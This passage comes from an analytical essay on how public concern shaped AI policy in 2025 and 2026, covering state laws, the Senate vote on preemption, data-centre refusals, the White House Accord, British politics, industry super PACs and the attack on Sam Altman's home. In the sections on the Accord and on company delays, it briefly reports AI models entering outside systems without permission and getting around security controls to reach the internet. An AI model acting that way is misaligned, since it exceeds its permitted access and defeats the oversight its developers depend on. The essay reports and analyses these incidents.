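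He then asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

| Duty on the developer | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as signed |
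|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Hire outside auditors | Yes | No | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Withhold an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | No | No |

The duties that survived are mostly ones that leading companies had already accepted voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and several of its rivals were publishing safety plans before the law required them. Public concern may explain why two governors wanted to sign something about AI safety, but the companies' objections better explain the content of what they signed. Culpepper's work on quiet politics would predict this, since voters notice whether a law passes much more readily than which clauses are missing.

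### The Senate vote on preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This is called preemption, because a national rule takes the place of state ones. Supporters in the Senate tied the measure to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with its main champion, Ted Cruz, then abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

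The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he knew he had lost, and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. A few Republicans, such as Blackburn, had decided the outcome, and concern about extinction played little part. Blackburn was worried about children online and about musicians in Nashville, whose voices Tennessee had protected from AI imitation.

Even so, this is one of the best cases for public influence. A poll for the Institute for Family Studies had found voters against the ban by about three to one. People Republican senators listened to also opposed it, including child-safety campaigners, 17 Republican governors and Steve Bannon. The public was also trying to stop a change, and most of the middle class's wins over the rich in American policy have come from blocking changes. However, the governors were also defending their own powers, and might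 have done so even if nobody had worried about AI.

The coalition later became more formal. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes Bannon joining progressives, unions and faith groups in supporting the 34 principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

Supporters of preemption kept trying. Republican leaders failed to add it to a defence bill in late 2025. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the White House and its allies in Congress began another push in June 2026.

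None of these efforts has produced a federal law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that states have so far led AI regulation in the US. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November elections, although Congress may now add a national standard. Preemption of state laws could return as part of that standard, because companies that accept federal rules will want something in exchange.

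### Local refusals of data centres

Residents have had their clearest victories over data centres. Data Center Watch estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025 and delayed another $46 billion. In December 2025 the council of Chandler, Arizona, voted 7–0 to reject a data centre, although Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator, had urged the city to approve it before the federal government took the choice away.

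In November 2026, voters in at least 38 jurisdictions approved bans or restrictions on data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton. These votes are unusually good evidence that public concern can change policy, because people voted only on data centres, the result became policy, and companies wanted the opposite outcome.

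The effect on AI development is much harder to see. Newton warns that companies can move data centres to other states or countries, "or even into space". After Tucson's council refused a data centre project, the developer carried on with the site just outside the city and switched to a cooling system that needs far less water. The US has more than 3,000 counties, so a company that 38 places have turned away can ask many others. Refusals could still slow AI if they became common enough to make sites scarce, or if a large state stopped all data centre construction.

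### The June 2026 order on access to models

The strongest American intervention was an executive order Trump signed in June 2026, which called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, argues that the result is licensing in practice, even though the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

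No campaign had come close to taking a leading model off the market before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June. The department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

There is little sign that voters were the reason. Security officials handle export controls, and Congress never voted on the framework. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to publish information about the framework. That same month, the White House was also trying again to block state AI laws, which voters supported. An administration trying to reassure voters would probably have published the information and left those laws alone.

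In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the US after Washington cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model. They now had evidence that an American official could switch off a tool their countries' economies were beginning to rely on. That gives other governments a reason to want a say in AI rules, but also a reason to build their own models.

### Trump's change of tone

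On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Fifteen days later he met the heads of the industry to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

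- the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use;
- an internal team checks that this monitoring works;
- an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again;
- independent members of the company's board oversee the whole system and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

The Accord creates no legal duties, though it acknowledges that governments might eventually write its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the companies' signatures as the solution.

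Recent incidents explain much of the Accord's text. The companies promised to stop their models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had just reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar failures. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) likewise presents the Accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures.

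The signatories were also thinking about public opinion. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Trump was five weeks away from an election, and most Americans wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. The incidents had worried voters, officials and executives in the same few weeks, so nobody can say which group's concern influenced the president.

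His policy changed much less than his language. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. A voluntary accord can calm voters and remove some of the pressure for a law, much as Reagan's missile defence plan took momentum away from the nuclear freeze movement.

During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomes it in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. American campaigners had asked for far more, but the hotline may outlast the other steps because two rivals that want to slow down together will need a way to tell each other when something has gone wrong.

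### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and several winners had campaigned against the AI industry. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for an immediate moratorium on new data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, whom he had called "the face of data centers". According to Newton, candidates the industry had spent heavily to help did poorly.

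AI was one cause among several. Newton himself lists high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption as reasons voters punished Republicans. No Democrat had won the governorship of Texas since 1990, and a national swing large enough to change that would probably also have elected candidates who never mentioned data centres. Only about 6% of voters had put AI among their top two issues that summer. They could have decided a close race, but many of them would have voted the same way regardless of AI.

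How politicians explain the election result may matter more than what caused it. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed AI guardrails and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Her fellow Democrat Greg Casar called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". If enough legislators believe this, the election will make AI a more influential political issue, whether or not it decided any seats.

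AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes Democrats' plans for AI bills as a sharp shift from a Republican-led Congress that declined to restrict AI. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, expects a bill on the most advanced models to pass within months and thinks Trump might sign it. But the president can veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses (Revell, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, 2026).

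Newton cites social media as a discouraging precedent. Congress debated it for years after the 2016 election but never passed meaningful regulation, which left the job mostly to judges and juries. Politicians who agreed that the platforms were harmful could not agree on what the harm was. The same could happen with AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) mentions bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. With that many bills, Congress can pass the easiest one and tell voters it has acted.

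### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

The most systematic attempt to turn concern about extinction into policy has been in the British Parliament, where ControlAI began briefing lawmakers in late 2024. By early 2026, more than 100 lawmakers had signed a statement containing the word "extinction", although people in Parliament had warned the group that nobody would. The signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

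By August the group counted more than 125 supporters in Britain and more than 30 in Canada. It had briefed over 400 lawmakers in four countries and the British prime minister's office, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*. The site gives part of the credit to the thousands of messages constituents sent. This is plausible but hard to check, because the group also briefed many of the same lawmakers.

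The total is still fewer than one in ten members of the two houses. The statement's demand for binding regulation of the most powerful systems was also less radical because it resembled existing Labour Party policy. Labour had promised much the same in its 2024 election manifesto, so Labour lawmakers who signed were asking their own government to keep that promise.

The UK government did not produce a bill, despite complaints about business confidence as well as safety. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), a speaker complained that ministers had promised binding rules and then stalled, which left companies unable to plan.

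Andy Burnham became prime minister later that year. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe found that AI was not a priority for him or his team. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie urged him to reconsider, arguing that low public awareness had held back action in 2024, but that support for regulation now reached 89% in some polls and that regulating could attract voters from both Reform UK and the Greens. By October the government was presenting itself as a world leader on AI rules while struggling to agree on how far they should go, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

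Parliament's committees pushed harder. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a power to stop a dangerous system. In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing regulators and did not indicate what Burnham would say on 30 November.

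### Burnham's statement and the postponed bill

On that day Burnham told senior MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI might improve itself without human control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles:

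- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

In the transcript that Byrne (2026) published as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham said his alarm had come from the AI Security Institute, the AI companies and other national leaders. The institute had written to him the day before, and *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes its warning that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the letter.

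He was also dealing with cyberattacks. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the national cyber security agency in November than in the previous six months combined, and a recent one, probably AI-enabled, had hit the government department that pays pensions and benefits. Together, the letter, the calls and the attacks explain the timing far better than public opinion, which had favoured regulation for years.

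ControlAI may still have helped. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked Burnham about the risk of losing control of AI, a question few MPs would have asked in 2023. Prime ministers have more reason to read a letter about a danger carefully if they know MPs will press them on it. Any effect would be hard to test, though, because Byrne's committee had taken its own evidence on AI safety.

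The government did not meet the lawmakers' demand. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has no timetable for a dedicated AI bill, and that Burnham, when asked about one, indicated that common international principles should come first. He hopes the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027 will adopt the compact, but he accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards before then.

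Burnham is asking other governments to adopt principles that his own has not yet put into law. This order is defensible, because most leading developers are American or Chinese and British rules alone can't restrain them. But Britain doesn't have to wait for the G20 to require incident reports and outside checks from companies that sell there.

When politicians and executives mention the public in these debates, they mostly talk about its trust. Burnham wants people to have confidence in AI as a force for good, and Byrne's committee fears that Britain will not adopt the technology widely if people distrust it. This gives worried citizens some leverage, because governments and companies need them as users. The focus on trust also favours measures that reassure people, such as audits, and a successful audit regime could increase demand for more powerful AI.

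### Delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two leading companies have also delayed their own work. OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models in September 2026 because an internal model had got around security controls to gain unauthorised access to the internet.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him giving two main reasons: to improve the security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and to improve its alignment. He says no incident prompted the delay, and he doesn't mention public pressure as a reason.

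Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that pressure on the industry to slow down had grown in recent months as models appeared to evade instructions. A company has reasons not to mention such pressure. An executive who admits to giving in to protesters invites more protests, and Anthropic had sold its shares to the public only eleven days earlier.

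In the essay, Amodei does describe a way for outside opinion to influence companies. He says he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become more interested in the practice, and customers and journalists can have a similar effect. If he is right, public concern may reach AI companies mainly through the few thousand people they most want to hire, many of whom have already signed letters about slowing down.

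Anthropic also has commercial reasons to want everyone to slow down. It would lose part of its lead if it slowed down and its rivals didn't, and Amodei uses the essay to propose laws that would bind those rivals. The laws would require risk assessments, independent testing and a limit on how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

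Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would set dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

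### Where public concern made a difference

The table sorts these decisions by how well public concern explains them. The middle group includes decisions that many voters welcomed but that officials or companies had strong reasons to make anyway.

| Explanation | Decision | Main reason for placing it here |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern plausibly mattered | Senate vote against preemption | Organised groups that Republican senators heeded opposed the ban |
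| | Local refusals of data centres | Residents or their councils decided, against companies' wishes |
| | Democrats' plans for AI bills | Legislators cite the election |
| Incidents, officials, experts or companies explain it better | The 2023 summit and Biden's order | Experts and company heads had direct access |
| | Veto of SB 1047 | Companies opposed it, and voters had no firm view |
| | June 2026 access order | Security tools, little public explanation |
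| | OpenAI's delay | A specific security failure |
| | Burnham's statement | He named the institute, the companies and other leaders |
| Nobody can tell them apart | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Voters wanted rules, and companies could live with these |
| | The Accord and Trump's change of tone | Incidents, an election and public worry coincided |
| | Anthropic's delay | Stated reasons omit the public, but the company cares about its reputation |
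| | The midterm results | AI was one of several issues |

Public concern has worked best when people were trying to stop something and had a nearby official to blame. It has done less to create new duties for AI companies. The two clear successes were mostly about children, musicians, water and electricity, so they support the campaigners who lead with everyday harms. ControlAI can correctly respond that those successes have not restrained the development of superintelligence.

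Public concern has probably had more influence than the table shows. A security official who wants to restrain a company will find it easier when voters approve, and executives may have disclosed incidents partly because they feared the reaction if journalists found out first. But these effects would have helped almost any policy on AI risk, so they are poor evidence for spending the next million dollars on advertising rather than on briefings or technical work.

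### Has any measure limited superintelligence?

No government has adopted a law that stops a company from developing superintelligence. Under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, a developer could train such a system as long as it published a safety plan, followed it and reported serious incidents. SB 1047 would have gone further, but it would mainly have limited the release and use of dangerous models.

The Commerce Department took two models away from Anthropic's customers for under three weeks. Such controls on release leave an important gap, because a company that can't sell a model may still use it internally to write code and run experiments for the next one. If AI does come to improve itself without human direction, this will probably happen inside a company before the public has seen the model.

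The European Union's AI Act is the broadest binding law on AI. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. But a company could still train the same model in Texas and keep it out of Europe. The EU began work on the law in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and added the rules for general-purpose models after the chatbot's success.

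Several proposals would come closer to a real limit. Amodei wants the law to block the training or use of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. That would be weaker than the ban Sanders wants, since a company could continue once it met the standard, and its effect would depend on who set the standard and how. Byrne's committee wants Britain to be able to stop dangerous systems, but has no bill to which it could add that power. The new US Congress can take up both Amodei's and Sanders's proposals when it meets in January 2027.

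## Industry opposition, polarisation and co-option

The AI industry spent heavily on the elections for the Congress that will consider these proposals. This is counter-mobilisation, organised opposition provoked by a movement's success. Most of the money went through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

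Much of that came from two rival networks. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network had raised more than $140 million, over 230 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years.

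Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave at least $20 million to a non-profit tied to Public First. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the donation was made on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own.

### What the money bought in 2026

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in the June Democratic primary. Stan estimates that Public First spent about $15 million for him, while *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts total spending by groups that favour AI safety at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores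 and said he would not take his cues from Anthropic or OpenAI.

After that, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of Leading the Future's autumn spending went to safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) says cryptocurrency super PACs also back near-certain winners, to reward friends and improve their win rate. Leading the Future's primary record is therefore poor evidence that its money changed any results, even though the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu lists 25 winners among the 28 candidates it backed.

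Its largest spending on a competitive race in November went to support the Republican Darline Graham for a Senate seat in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts it at nearly $4.1 million.

Campaigners shouldn't infer much from these losses either. Most Republicans backed by either network lost, whether the network wanted more regulation or less. They included a House candidate in Alabama on whom Public First had spent $960,000. The national swing to the Democrats is a more likely explanation than the networks' positions on regulation.

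The money may also be meant to influence politicians more than voters. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs want politicians to know that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry will become a target. So far the threat looks weak. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won his state Senate race after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and attacking super PAC money in his campaign. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

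But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million. Companies can also lobby over the wording of bills, which few voters follow, and hire creators, as AI safety groups do. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes a campaign by Build American AI, a non-profit linked to industry donors, that pays influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's.

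### Whether donors manufactured the fear

Some of the industry's allies say the public worries about AI only because rich donors paid for the worry. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the charge to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI. She estimated that a few donors, chiefly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given more than $1 billion to study or reduce that risk. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the US thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

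Weiss-Blatt is right that the money comes from a small circle, and some of it pays for videos whose viewers may not know who funded them. But much of the $1 billion went to technical research and to institutions that the public never hears from. Public concern rose most between 2022 and 2023, before the current spending on creators and advertising began. People in most of Europe are also nervous about AI, so the difference between China and the US is part of a wider pattern.

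The best reply came from Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism. He pointed out that most people fear cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If donors had bought public opinion, the public would presumably share their fears. This reply is also awkward for campaigners, because it implies that their own spending has had little to do with the concern they now hope to use.

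### How climate opinion divided

A movement that needs a treaty has to have support from both parties, because neither has held the two thirds of US Senate seats required to approve one since the 1960s.

Climate change shows how quickly a shared concern can split. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright compared Gallup polls in *A Widening Gap* (2008). In the late 1990s, nearly half of Democrats and nearly half of Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. Ten years later, the parties were more than 30 points apart. The recent figures on AI look uncomfortably similar:

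| Group | Belief | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Effects of warming have begun | Nearly half, late 1990s | About three quarters, 2008 |
| Republicans | Effects of warming have begun | Nearly half, late 1990s | About four in ten, 2008 |
| Liberals | Worried AI could end humanity | 42%, 2023 | 61%, 2026 |
| Conservatives | Worried AI could end humanity | 45%, 2023 | 44%, 2026 |

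In both cases the left became much more worried, while concern on the right barely changed. The gap on AI opened in three years, although it was measured with YouGov's online panel, which is less reliable than Gallup's random samples.

In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula used decades of American news coverage to study why Republicans had become more doubtful about climate change. They argue that Republicans were reacting largely against Democratic politicians, whose support for climate action appeared increasingly often in the news. Coverage of prominent sceptics seemed to matter less. If that is right, famous supporters from one party can turn the other party's voters against a campaign, even as they draw attention to it. Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president, made climate change better known than any scientist had, but he also made it look like a Democratic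 cause.

The division then made climate laws easier to undo. No Republican in Congress had voted for the clean energy subsidies that a Republican Congress cut in 2025.

AI has not yet polarised along party lines. Most Republicans still think AI is developing too fast, and Republican governors and senators helped defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws. Both AI super PAC networks have a Republican arm and a Democratic arm. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing.

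Still, Democrats and Republicans are now both concerned about AI but to different degrees, and the November election may widen the gap. Democrats who believe that AI helped them win will have good reason to make it their party's issue. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit on AI policy, also thinks money from rival camps has polarised officials into either embracing AI safety or pushing back against it. Campaigners could reduce the risk of polarisation by giving Republicans such as Fiefia as much publicity as they give Sanders, even where Sanders would attract more viewers.

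### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Security staff put out the fire and nobody was hurt. Police then arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), federal officials say he was carrying kerosene and a document that described a plan to kill Altman, referred to humanity's "impending extinction" and appeared to name other AI executives.

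A Texas man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's San Francisco home faces federal charges involving explosives and an unregistered firearm (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). State prosecutors also charged him with attempted murder. At a July court appearance, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing and new details emerged about the defendant's mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The charges had not yet been proved.

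Supporters of the industry quickly blamed the people who warn about extinction. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, wrote that "the doomers" should look at what they had "helped incite". Weiss-Blatt made the argument more carefully in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). She accepted that campaigners had not called for violence, but thought talk of imminent doom could still radicalise young, anxious followers.

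The man suspected of firebombing Sam Altman's home had used the online forums of two campaign groups. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its server over two years, none of them an explicit call to violence. In one he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). Stop AI, which uses civil disobedience, said he had asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after its members told him it would.

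In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. Stop AI says it removed him that year and remains committed to nonviolence.

Campaigners reply that AI executives, including Altman, have issued the same warnings, and that nobody can discuss a danger to everyone's life without frightening some people. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people too easily confuse groups seeking regulation with groups that want to destroy technology. People can also turn to violence without believing that AI will cause extinction. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and he found a note reading "No data centers".

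These replies show that it would be unfair to hold PauseAI responsible for the attack, but they don't remove the problem of scale. If just one person in a hundred million responded to the message with violence, a campaign that reached a billion people would produce ten attackers. That rate is invented, but moderating a forum can't reduce the real one to zero, because most of the audience will never join a forum.

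Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run a non-profit that recruits people to work on AI risk, says that preventing radicalisation has to be a continuing effort. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI thinks that peaceful protest helps by giving people "something other than violence to do". That is plausible, though there is little evidence either way. If she is right, videos that end by inviting viewers to a meeting would be better than videos that only frighten them.

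### What violence does to a movement

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the US between 1960 and 1972. He found that peaceful protests, especially those attacked by police or mobs, led newspapers and members of Congress to talk about civil rights. Counties near peaceful protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. When protesters started the violence, the discussion shifted to crime and riots.

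Wasow then used rainfall, as the Tea Party study did, to isolate the effect of the riots that followed Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968. He estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. Richard Nixon won that year's popular vote by less than one percentage point, so even the lowest estimate could have decided the election.

The range is wide, and violence doesn't always have this effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in 2019 that the 1992 Los Angeles riot increased local support for spending on public schools. Both studies are about crowds with long-standing grievances, whereas one person attacked Altman's home. But AI campaigners, like the civil rights movement, need support from people who don't already agree with them, so they should give more weight to Wasow's result than to the Los Angeles study.

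Radical groups that do not attack people may benefit moderate ones. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in 2022 in two experiments on animal rights and climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. When one group used radical tactics, participants supported a moderate group in the same movement more, because the moderate group looked reasonable by comparison. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

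Researchers including members of Social Change Lab found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after Just Stop Oil, a group known for disruptive climate protests, blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth, a much milder organisation. The survey had no comparison group, so other events that week may explain part of the change.

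The benefit depends on people telling the groups apart. PauseAI expelled Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law, according to Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US. After the attack, journalists still had to explain that PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI were three different organisations. A voter who thinks they are one group won't give PauseAI credit for being the moderate one.

### Who would use the political will

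Some people who want a treaty worry that a mass movement will succeed and then lose control of its success. This is co-option, the takeover of a movement's political support by actors with other aims. The argument has four steps:

1. Campaigners persuade millions of people that something must stop AI companies.
2. Those campaigners are amateurs compared with the companies, parties and states around them.
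3. Skilled political actors tend to take over large amounts of public support that nobody firmly controls.
4. Nothing guarantees that these actors will want what the campaigners wanted.

In one scenario, leading AI companies set up a body to regulate themselves and win it a seat on the panel that decides which research is allowed. The panel blocks their competitors, while the companies continue their own work under an exemption for "safety research". The public believes it has won, but superintelligence is still developed.

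People who make this argument often cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 after farmers and merchants complained about unfair railway charges. Five years later Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who was about to become attorney general, advised a railway president not to fight the commission. He wrote that it satisfied "the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while its supervision was almost entirely nominal. In 1935 Congress put road haulage under the commission, which then protected railways and existing haulage firms from new competitors.

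In 1906 Congress gave the commission the power to cap railway charges, and over the next decade it refused increases that the railways badly wanted. It served the public for some of its life and the industry for much of the rest. Co-option therefore remains a risk long after a law passes, and a movement that disbands after winning will not notice it.

Something similar may already be happening with AI. Anthropic is the best-funded supporter of stronger AI rules, and opposing super PACs say those rules would favour it. A company can sincerely want safety and still prefer the rules it would find easiest to meet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them.

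A movement can also drift from its original aim without anyone taking it over. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that half of its recruits care more about other harms than about extinction. Those recruits might reasonably leave if a strong law on jobs or data centres passed. The director says that volunteers try to bring every conversation with politicians and journalists back to extinction. ControlAI's leaders worry that a successful campaign could give rise to a general anti-technology movement, which is one reason they keep their message so narrow.

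PauseAI's leaders take the danger of co-option seriously and have described several safeguards:

- **A precise demand.** Allied policy experts should draft treaty terms in advance and look for loopholes, so that members can recognise a fake version.
- **Shared control.** National groups and the central organisation both hold power, which makes it harder to capture the movement by winning over a few people.
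- **Training.** Organisers learn to expect companies to imitate the movement's language.
- **Independence from parties.** No party can claim the whole membership.

In one case, a volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI. Within minutes, an organiser from another country who had worked on climate change warned that companies could use them for greenwashing, as they had used environmental labels. The quick warning is encouraging, but this was a friendly discussion among a few committed people, and the safeguards have not been tested in a situation such as a government offering half of what the movement wants a month before an election.

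Defenders of the movement also say that a captured regulator would be better than none, since a few licensed companies would race less than dozens of unlicensed ones. Development may indeed be slower, but companies that the law protects from competition become richer and harder to regulate later, and they could use the extra time to build the same systems. The more convincing defence is that public anger about AI is growing with or without PauseAI. If somebody is going to direct that anger, campaigners who want a treaty have a reason to compete to do so.

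### Whether warnings speed up the race

The oldest objection to raising the alarm about AI is that it has already backfired. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. They founded OpenAI that December. Rogelberg recounts that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in early 2021 over disagreements about safety. On this account, each group heard that AI was dangerous and decided it should be the one to build it.

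Critics expect governments to behave the same way. One precedent is the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which warned President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb. It helped to start the American effort that built one, while Germany never came close. However, the letter asked for more American research, while AI campaigners are asking for a halt.

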